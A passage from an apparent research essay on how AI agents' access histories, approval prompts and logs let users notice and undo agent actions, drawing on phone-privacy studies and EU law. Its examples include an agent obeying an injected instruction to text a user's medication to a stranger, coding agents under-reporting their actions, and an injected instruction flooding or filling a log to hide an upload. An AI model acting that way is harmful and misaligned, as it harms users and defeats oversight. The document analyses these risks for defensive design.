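| Laptop, watching a talk | 15 of 37 (41%) | 41 of 44 (93%) |
| Laptop, working on paper | 2 of 37 (5%) | 26 of 44 (59%) |
| Simulated phone, secret camera use | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 (84%) |
| Simulated phone, secret microphone use | 4 of 19 (21%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |

The laptop figures may be somewhat high because they come from the list of events, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. A bigger weakness is that each person saw the larger signal only a few times in one session. A pop-up that appeared every day might soon get as little attention as the dot, and if an agent made a call every five seconds, a five-second pop-up would always be on the screen. Designers who want people to notice a signal have to save it for rare events, such as a message to someone new.

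### Understanding what an entry means

The red camera symbol was much easier to notice than the light, but no easier to understand. Of the 44 people shown the symbol, 11 reported that the webcam had started recording during the computer task, compared with 14 of the 37 who had just the light. One participant remembered "a few red arrows or shapes". The light confused people too. In the first experiment, 20 of the 44 who picked it from the list did not also pick "the webcam began recording", although some may not have realised they could choose both.

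A written history of access can be hard to understand. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Big Step Forward?*, tested Apple's App Privacy Report in a discussion with 12 iPhone users aged 20 to 25, all students at one Chinese university. After trying it for about six minutes, most could not fully understand it. They had particular trouble with the internet domains because they didn't know which companies owned the domains or why an app would contact them.

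The twelve students also wanted to know what apps did with the data. One could guess why a map needed the location, but asked "why would a flashlight app need my location?" The students don't represent all iPhone owners, but older or less educated people would probably not find the domain list any easier.

The students generally trusted the report to be accurate and complete because it came from the phone's own monitoring. That trust is a problem when an agent's history has gaps. If "Ran merge_receipts.py" has no files listed under it, a trusting reader will probably conclude that the script opened none, unless the entry shows that file access wasn't recorded.

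The names of permissions can mislead people. In a 2011 quiz, 302 Android users each answered three questions about what various permissions allowed, and only eight got all three right. In a related laboratory session, 25 people read the permissions of an app they used and judged whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine were right, and eleven wrongly thought it could, often because they assumed that internet access or a permission under "Phone calls" included texting.

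Android has since replaced the permission lists that people saw when they installed an app, but the same problem arises with agents. An agent can read someone's mail in a browser, so a person who sees "Browser: 44 steps" and no line for mail may wrongly conclude that the agent did not read her mail.

People judge an access much better when they know what was accessed and what they were doing at the time. In late 2014, 36 people spent a week with Android phones that logged every request for protected data. Three-quarters of the requests came when nothing on the screen suggested that the app was running. Afterwards, participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had requested a sensitive resource, and chose from five options which resource it was. They were right 44% of the time for apps they could see or otherwise knew were running, and 29% of the time for hidden apps. Random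 guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

Participants then learned what the app had been doing and decided whether they would have blocked the request. They wanted to block 149 of 423 requests, most often because the app didn't seem to need the data for its job. So people who could barely guess what an app was doing still had clear opinions once they knew. An agent's history could give users such facts by showing their request next to each access. Users would need no technical knowledge to see that an entry like "Moved your dinner: opened a letter from your clinic" looks wrong.

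Wang and colleagues built software that labels each access with a likely purpose, which a language model infers from the access's stack trace and the app's description and privacy policy. In one weather app, the traces showed which location reading was for the forecast and which was for ads. A label such as "ads" would answer the flashlight question, as long as readers understood that a model had inferred it and might be wrong.

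People also struggle to find faults in agents' records. In Dai and colleagues' tests, groups of three readers caught only 37% of the altered records, though missing or invented entries are hard to detect. An unexpected phone number in an accurate record should be easier to find, if the reader reaches that line.

A summary makes a user more likely to notice, understand and act on the record, but it can also give her false confidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* distinguishes two risks. One is compression, where a short result hides the step that mattered. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found extensive compression in coding agents, whose final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The other is substitution, where the system that acted also writes the explanation and checks its own work. Having ordinary software build the summary from logged calls avoids substitution, but the summary still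 leaves things out.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* also cites earlier research in which people accepted an AI's recommendation when checking it would have taken more effort than relying on it. If that holds for agents, linking each summary line to the underlying calls may help little unless the line gives readers a reason to follow the link. For example, "2 messages sent, 1 to a new number" might give them a reason to check, unlike "2 messages sent".

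### A panel that waits and a message that arrives

People have to go into their phone's settings to see Android's Privacy Dashboard or Apple's App Privacy Report, and many don't know these exist. None of the 12 students had heard of Apple's report, although most were concerned about privacy. One had it switched on, but not on purpose. After trying it, all 12 said they would use it in future. This is weak evidence, because people often say this to researchers who have just shown them something.

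Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, followed 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks in 2022. Only 20 had a version of Android with the privacy dashboard. Eleven of them didn't know about it, two knew but had never used it, and seven had used it, mostly less than once a month. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers, because the dashboard is meant for occasional use. That is fair, but the eleven who didn't know about it couldn't have used it when they needed it.

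Reminding people that permission settings exist doesn't seem to be enough to get them to change them. After the first week, a questionnaire pointed participants to Android's permission screens and asked them to have a look. The number of permission changes did not differ significantly between the first and second weeks.

Messages with specific facts did better in an older experiment. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) studied 23 people using their own Android phones. For the first week, the researchers only collected data. Then they gave participants access to AppOps, a hidden Android panel that listed which apps had used each permission and let participants block them. For the last eight days, the researchers also sent one message a day stating, for example, how many times apps had accessed the participant's location in the past two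 weeks. Each message named three of the apps and had a button that opened the panel.

| | Panel only, 7 days | Panel and daily messages, 8 days |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened the panel | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Times they opened it | 51 | 69, of which 53 from a message |
| People who restricted a permission | 15 | 16 |
| Permissions they restricted | 272 | 122, of which 95 after a message |

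The panel was useful on its own, as participants made most of their restrictions before the daily messages began. But the researchers had announced the panel by email and text message, and its use fell from 39% of participants on the third day to 4% on the last day of that week. The daily messages brought people back, and five participants who had restricted nothing in their first week with the panel made restrictions in the second. The experiment had no comparison group that kept the panel without getting messages, so it can't show exactly how much the messages added.

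The messages worked partly because the numbers shocked people. One man learned that apps had accessed his data thousands of times within days, traced much of it to a weather app, and removed the app. People were also more likely to open the panel when the counts were higher. But a large count would be a poor warning sign for an agent, because sixty mail reads are normal in the refund task and even one file read would be out of place while rescheduling a dinner. An agent's message should focus on access that doesn't fit the request, even if it happened only once.

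People can also dismiss a message because it arrives at a bad time. One woman received a message at work and tapped "keep sharing" to get rid of it, although she would otherwise have changed the setting. Another participant was out running when a message covered the running app, and dismissed it in confusion. Participants ignored a third of the 125 messages, and only 17 led to a restriction within ten minutes. Participants were less likely to open the panel when a second message about the same kind of data arrived four days after the first.

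A message and a history work best together. The message gets a user's attention and can arrive while she still remembers what she was doing. If she is out running when it arrives, the history lets her look into it later.

People often restrict a permission because they don't need the feature it supports. Participants in the two-week study gave reasons for 682 of the permissions they revoked, and could choose more than one. They chose "I didn't need the feature" for 357 and concern about privacy for 212, and said they hadn't thought about it for 135. Three of the people who had blocked apps through AppOps later reversed a restriction because something had stopped working. An agent's unneeded permissions are harder to identify, because one that looks unused today may be essential to a later task.

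### Approving one action after another

Users will notice a prompt before each action, since nothing happens until they answer, but frequent prompts are hard to keep paying attention to. If the refund agent asked before each of its 120 calls, the woman would face a prompt every five seconds for ten minutes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that constant approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. She also wants her refund, which gives her a reason to click "allow" whether or not the action is safe.

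Phone designers faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2014, on the phones that logged every request, apps asked for a dozen of the most sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour. Nobody could answer that many prompts, so phones generally ask the first time an app requests a permission and then save the answer.

The remembered answer is often wrong for later requests. When participants in that experiment judged two requests by the same app for the same permission, their answers matched only 51% of the time. They matched 84% of the time when the app was also visible both times or hidden both times. People's decisions depended on the situation, including whether the app was visible, as well as on the app and the permission.

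An agent's "always allow" button has the same weakness, and it is worse because the situation changes with every task. If a woman chooses it so that her agent can message three friends about Saturday, the software will also treat a later text to a stranger as approved. If she had approved messages only to those three friends, the text to the stranger would need a new approval.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes asking for human attention before actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or uncertain, or that affect someone other than the user. In the refund task, that might mean two prompts instead of 120, one for the email and one for the form. Two prompts are few enough to read, but each prompt must give her enough detail to judge the action. For a message, that means showing the stranger's number and the words "blood thinner" rather than just asking "Send message?"

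Designers can't infer from the phone results how many people would read even two prompts. Researchers could measure this in a laboratory by giving an agent an ordinary task, adding one request that clearly doesn't belong, and counting how many people approve it. They should repeat the test after several weeks of use, because people who read the prompts at first may later click them away unread.

### Stopping, revoking and undoing

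Someone who discovers that an app has listened to a meeting can revoke its microphone permission. This does not recover the recording, but an app that records people without their knowledge will often do so again, and revoking the permission prevents that. With an agent, the worst damage may come from a single action that it never repeats, and the user may need several different remedies.

| Remedy | What it can do | What it leaves |
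|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Prevent calls that the agent has not yet made | Completed calls, and perhaps a script that is still running |
| Revoke a token | Block later requests that use the token | Copies of the data, and other ways into the account |
| Restore a file or setting | Bring back an earlier version, if one exists | Whatever other people did with the changed version |
| Cancel a booking or purchase | Reverse the transaction, if the seller allows it | Fees, missed deadlines and lost places |
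| Write to the recipient | Correct a mistake or ask for deletion | The disclosure itself |

A user who wants to stop a run has to act fast. In the dinner example, the agent searched the woman's files at 18:05:21 and texted her medication to the stranger at 18:05:34. If her phone had displayed a large message at the moment of the search, she would have had 13 seconds to see it, realise that moving a dinner doesn't require her medical letters, and press stop. People can notice a signal in that time. In the webcam experiment, everyone who looked at the camera during the computer task did so within four seconds. But Almuhimedi and colleagues counted responses made within ten minutes of a message, and the agent finished its whole job in about half a minute.

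The stop button also has to apply to everything the agent has started. If the host only stops asking the model for new calls, a sub-agent may finish its own task, and a script may keep uploading files. The host can't stop a request that has already reached the airline's server. After a stop, the user needs to see which actions finished, which the software cancelled and which have an unknown outcome.

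A short delay would give users a more realistic chance to stop a message. Some mail services already hold outgoing messages for a few seconds so that the sender can take them back. An agent's host could hold messages to unfamiliar recipients for five minutes and notify the user in the meantime, while messages to friends would still go out at once. The delay wouldn't help a user who was asleep, so the most sensitive messages would have to wait for the user's approval.

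Revoking a token is the closest equivalent to revoking a phone permission. It stops the agent's later requests through that connection, although a service that doesn't check with the issuer each time may accept the token until it expires. Revoking the token doesn't affect an agent that is logged in to the same account through a browser. The woman would have to end that session separately, which she can do only if she knows it exists. A good history would therefore show that the agent had used her mail and whether it got in through a token, a browser session or her password.

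An agent's changes to files are the easiest to undo, provided that something saved a copy beforehand. Restoring a snapshot of the whole folder is simple, but it also discards whatever the user has done there since. Saving separate versions of each file avoids this, but the history must then identify which files the agent changed. Otherwise, a user whose agent altered seven receipts may restore the six she knows about and miss the seventh.

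Some actions can't be fully undone. She can move the dinner back to Friday if the restaurant still has the table, and she can dispute a purchase, though the seller may keep a fee. She can't make the stranger forget that she takes a blood thinner. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives a similar example from software work, in which a developer can restore a repository to an earlier state, but a message the agent sent remains public.

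### Whether a record comes too late

The case against after-the-fact records is that they can make a system look accountable while leaving users to check it when it is too late to prevent anything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls this the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because nobody has to watch each step, but the less people watch, the more they depend on other safeguards, of which a log is only one.

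Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers, to see which safeguards developers and researchers clearly describe.

| What the document clearly described | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Control over the agent's tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Points where someone can step in | 6 |
| Checks by something independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery after a wrong action | 2 |
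| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

The count is evidence that people who write about agents have given far more attention to recording actions than to repairing them. It doesn't measure what products do. A company may have a good recovery process that it has never published, and a research paper on how agents choose tools has little reason to discuss refunds. The sample also favoured documents with a lot of technical detail.

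A record read after one harm can still help the user prevent the next, which answers the paradox. If the history leads the woman to the false email from the restaurant, she can delete it before another agent reads it and follows the same instruction. She can also keep her clinic's letters out of the agent's reach and limit its messages to people she knows. Participants in Almuhimedi and colleagues' study did much the same when they learned what their apps had been doing and blocked the apps from doing more.

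A record can also limit the damage from an action that nobody can undo. If a user learns on the same day that a script has uploaded her passport scan, she can report it and watch for misuse of her identity, whereas a year later someone may already have opened an account in her name. To get a refund from a seller or an explanation from the agent's maker, she needs to know what the agent sent, to whom and when.

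Each side is right about some actions. A history is enough for the sixty mail reads, most of which are harmless. A history with an undo button is enough for a moved calendar entry. A message that would give a stranger medical information has to be checked before it is sent, and the record is there in case that check fails.

Redress also depends on the agent's maker, which must be willing to accept complaints, able to find the action in its records and have the power to correct it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier that the user, the company and anyone else affected can refer to, with a different level of detail for each. An outsider might see only the action that involved them, the responsible organisation and a way to request a correction. The buyer who took his family to Matt Robb's building was such an outsider, and even a thorough access history on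 Robb's phone would not have helped him.

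## The record as a privacy risk and a legal duty

To complain about the text the agent sent to the stranger, the woman needs its wording, the number it went to and the clinic letter where the agent found her medication details. Anyone else who read this information would learn about her health. Phone designers largely avoided this problem because an entry in the microphone timeline contains little beyond an app, a sensor and a time. But a useful agent log may contain message text, file names, search terms and the credentials for her accounts.

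### One log entry at three levels of detail

Even the entry for a harmless action can be sensitive. In the dinner example, the agent texted three guests the new time. A log could store that call in any of these invented forms:

```
APP AND TIME
18:05     Messaging

ACTION
18:05:31  Sent 1 message to Ana, Ben and Chloe
          Request: "move Friday's dinner and tell the guests"

FULL CALL
18:05:31  send_message
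          to:       555-0101, 555-0102, 555-0103
          text:     "Dinner is now Saturday at eight, same place"
          token:    the credential for her messaging account
          context:  dinner entry, restaurant's email, clinic's letter
```

The last line is there because some logs save everything in the model's context at the time of each tool call. The agent had opened the clinic's letter eight seconds earlier, so the full log entry for a text about dinner would include the names of her two drugs.

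| Level | What a thief could learn | What an employer could learn | What an abusive partner could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| App and time | She lets an agent use her messages | She used the agent at 18:05, perhaps on a work phone | She was in touch with someone |
| Action | Her friends' names, which would help in a scam | She ran a private errand, and for whom | Whom she is about to meet |
| Full call | How to send messages as her until the token expires | She takes medicine for epilepsy | Where she will be on Saturday at eight |

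No level of detail suits all three cases. Leaving out the full call would protect her from the thief and mostly from the employer, but the guests' names alone may give a controlling partner enough to use against her. Yet she needs those names to check that the agent texted the right people.

Companies often have good reasons to log what agents do at work, but the log also covers the staff who use them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research by Chappidi and colleagues in which record-keeping for accountability changed how people worked and increased surveillance. Only nine of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance.

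### What each safeguard protects against

Storing the log on the phone keeps it out of a data breach at the agent's maker, and encryption stops a thief who has the phone but not the passcode. Apple does both with its App Privacy Report. Neither stops a partner who knows the passcode from opening the history. If the agent runs in the cloud, its maker may have a second copy that the phone's owner can't see.

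Keeping entries for only a short time protects against all of these people, because nobody can read a deleted entry. It is the simplest safeguard, but it also has the biggest drawback for the user, who loses the entry too.

Redaction, or removing the sensitive parts, works best for credentials. A history should show that the agent used a token, but it never needs to include the token. The software that stores the token can leave it out of the entry.

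Phone numbers are harder to protect. If the software blacks them out, the woman can't see that one text went to a stranger. It could replace each number with a digest, so that two texts to the same number still match. But there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a thief could use a computer to calculate every digest and find the one that matches. Mixing a secret value into each digest prevents this, unless the thief also gets the secret.

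For message text, a link to the copy in her messaging app is usually safer than a second copy in the log.

### Android's trade between detail and time

Android's log of what leaves its sealed-off Private Compute Core makes the owner choose between detail and time, as an agent's history would. Android Authority reported that the "Limited" setting records only a subset of the data but lasts up to three days, against 12 hours for "Detailed", and that both stop at 100 megabytes (MB). If data arrives at *r* MB an hour and the time limit is *T* hours, then

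hours covered = min(*T*, 100 / *r*)

At 5 MB an hour, the detailed log runs for its full 12 hours and reaches 60 MB. At 20 MB an hour, it is full after five hours. The detailed log can average 8.3 MB an hour over its 12 hours, about six times the 1.4 MB an hour that the limited log can average over its three days.

That seems a sensible trade for someone investigating a problem that happens every day. She can turn on the detailed log, wait for the problem, download the file and delete it. The detailed log is much less useful for an agent's one-off mistake, because she would have to turn it on before she knew anything was wrong. The page also has a section for summaries of particular features, which may be enough for most owners.

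The size cap would matter more for agents. The table applies it to the refund task's 120 calls, with invented but plausible sizes for the three kinds of entry.

| Kind of entry | Size of one entry | Size of the refund task | Such tasks in 100 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| App and time | 100 bytes | 12 kilobytes | About 8,300 |
| Action | 1 kilobyte | 120 kilobytes | About 830 |
| Full call | 100 kilobytes | 12 MB | 8 |

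If the log stored every call in full, someone who ran two such tasks a day would reach the cap in just over four days, even if the settings page listed a longer retention period. An attacker could also exploit the cap. If the log overwrites its oldest entries, an injected instruction could make the agent open a thousand harmless web pages to push out the one entry that mattered. If the log stops recording when it is full, the instruction could make the agent fill it first and then send the passport scan. Keeping a small entry for every call, and full detail only for the few that send, spend or delete something, would make both attacks much harder.

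### Deleting the log and losing the evidence

A woman who shares a phone with a controlling partner may need to delete her AI agent's access history quickly. But the partner can delete it too, for example after using her agent to send messages in her name. If an airline's lawyers later ask what her agent submitted, she will have no record to show them.

The software could mark a deletion with a line such as "Entries from 18:00 to 19:00 deleted at 20:12". An auditor would want that line because it distinguishes a deleted hour from one with no activity. But it might be as dangerous for the woman as the entries were, since her partner could demand to know what she had removed. On a personal phone, her safety seems more important than the auditor's need, so deletion there should leave no trace, while a company's log of its own agents should keep the line.

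*When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes keeping records of different types of action for different periods, and preserving selected records once a dispute begins. For example, a company might delete records of file reads after a week and records of sent messages after six months. If someone complained about a message, the company would keep the records connected to it until it had settled the complaint.

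This protects only people who discover the problem in time. If the software deletes entries after seven days and she hears about the text on day nine, there is nothing left to preserve. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest an agent's action afterwards, but they found few documented deployments that reliably make actions traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and contestable.

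### Different views for different readers

A company can also keep one detailed record and show each reader only part of it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* describes views for four kinds of reader. All of them use the same action identifier, so that a later explanation still refers to the original event. The last column applies the idea to the message in which Muse gave a buyer Matt Robb's address.

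| Reader | What the view contains | What it might show about Muse's message |
|---|---|---|
| User | Important steps and the current state | Muse sent your address, and the buyer expects to collect the item |
| Developer | Every step and error | The calls that led to the message |
| Auditor | Permissions, approvals, overrides, and versions of the policy, model and software | Whether Robb had allowed Muse to share the address |
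| Affected third party | The action that involved that person, its claimed basis, the responsible company and a way to get it corrected | An agent arranged this pickup for the seller, and here is where to complain |

The buyer's view is the most valuable of the four because today he would probably get nothing. It is also the hardest to provide safely, because the company would have to check that the person asking is the buyer. Otherwise, anyone could get Robb's address by claiming to have received it.

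The underlying record is just as sensitive when there are separate views of it. A thief who breaks into the company's database gets the developer's version, and the company can read every version.

Giving users a view of the record now has broad support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from the large AI companies and government safety institutes. A companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under one of them, auditability, developers should build an interface where users can check what an agent has done for them. The report also cites OpenAI's earlier proposal of an "action ledger", which would let users audit an agent without the delay of approving each step.

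Under the same principle, developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans and how what it read influenced the agent. These logs would contain nearly everything in the full entry for the dinner text, and more. Bengio and colleagues also report Google's warning that logs become targets for attack and need their own protection. The principle doesn't limit what developers may keep or for how long, and it has no legal force.

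### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that reschedules dinners and claims refunds probably falls outside both.

Three articles of the EU AI Act set out the logging duties. Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, support monitoring after its release, and let the organisations that use it monitor how it works.

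Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, how much to log is open to argument. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Logging roles, delegation and oversight as well would make the logs more useful to investigators, but it would also record more of what the staff do.

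Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name. They must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Android, by comparison, keeps its assistant history for seven days.

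Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. A provider that stores the log only on the customer's phone may therefore have no duty to keep it, so the most private design could also offer the weakest legal guarantee that evidence is preserved.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

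People who use AI for purely personal activities don't have to keep a record, because the AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to them. This exemption appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law.

None of the three articles gives anyone a right to read the logs. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. An applicant could therefore learn that an AI system assessed her without learning which of her documents it opened.

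### The right of access and the Pankki S ruling

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask a "controller", whoever decides why and how to process their personal data, for a copy of that data. They can also ask why the controller processes it, who receives it and how long the controller will store it. Under Article 12, the answer must be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

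The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on how this right applies to logs in *Case C-579/21* (2023). An employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who was also a customer, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why.

The bank explained that he had advised a customer who was owed money by someone with his surname, so it had checked whether he was that debtor and had a conflict of interest. It found no conflict. But it refused to name the employees, and Finland's data protection authority rejected his complaint, reasoning that the logs were the employees' personal data and not his.

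In June 2023, the court held that he had a right to know the dates and purposes of the consultations, according to the CJEU's press release *Every person has the right to know* (2023). He had no general right to the names of employees who had followed the bank's instructions. A person can get those names only if they are essential for exercising GDPR rights and the controller takes the employees' own rights into account.

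If a bank's AI agent looked through a customer's file, the same reasoning should let the customer ask when and why. The bank would also find it harder to withhold the agent's name, because software has no privacy to protect. But the ruling concerned human staff, so a court would still have to confirm both points. The bank may also struggle to explain why the agent looked. Every employee of Pankki S who had handled the man's data had given the auditors a reason, but an agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

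The woman's rights are less certain when the agent is her own. If the agent's maker stores her conversations and tool calls in the cloud and decides how to use them, the maker is probably a controller, and she can ask it for the personal data in them. If the log exists only on her phone, there may be no controller to ask. Her friends' numbers could also complicate her request, because her right to a copy must not harm the rights of others.

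So neither law gives her a right to a readable history of what her agent did. The AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but not to show them to users. The GDPR lets people see data that a company already holds, but it doesn't require the company to have recorded which files a script opened. A controller also normally has a month to answer a request, so a request can't replace a page she can open the same evening.

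The two laws may be more useful together. If an employer uses a new agent to screen job applications in 2028, the AI Act would probably require the employer to keep the agent's logs for at least six months. A rejected applicant could use the GDPR to ask when the agent consulted her data and for what purpose.
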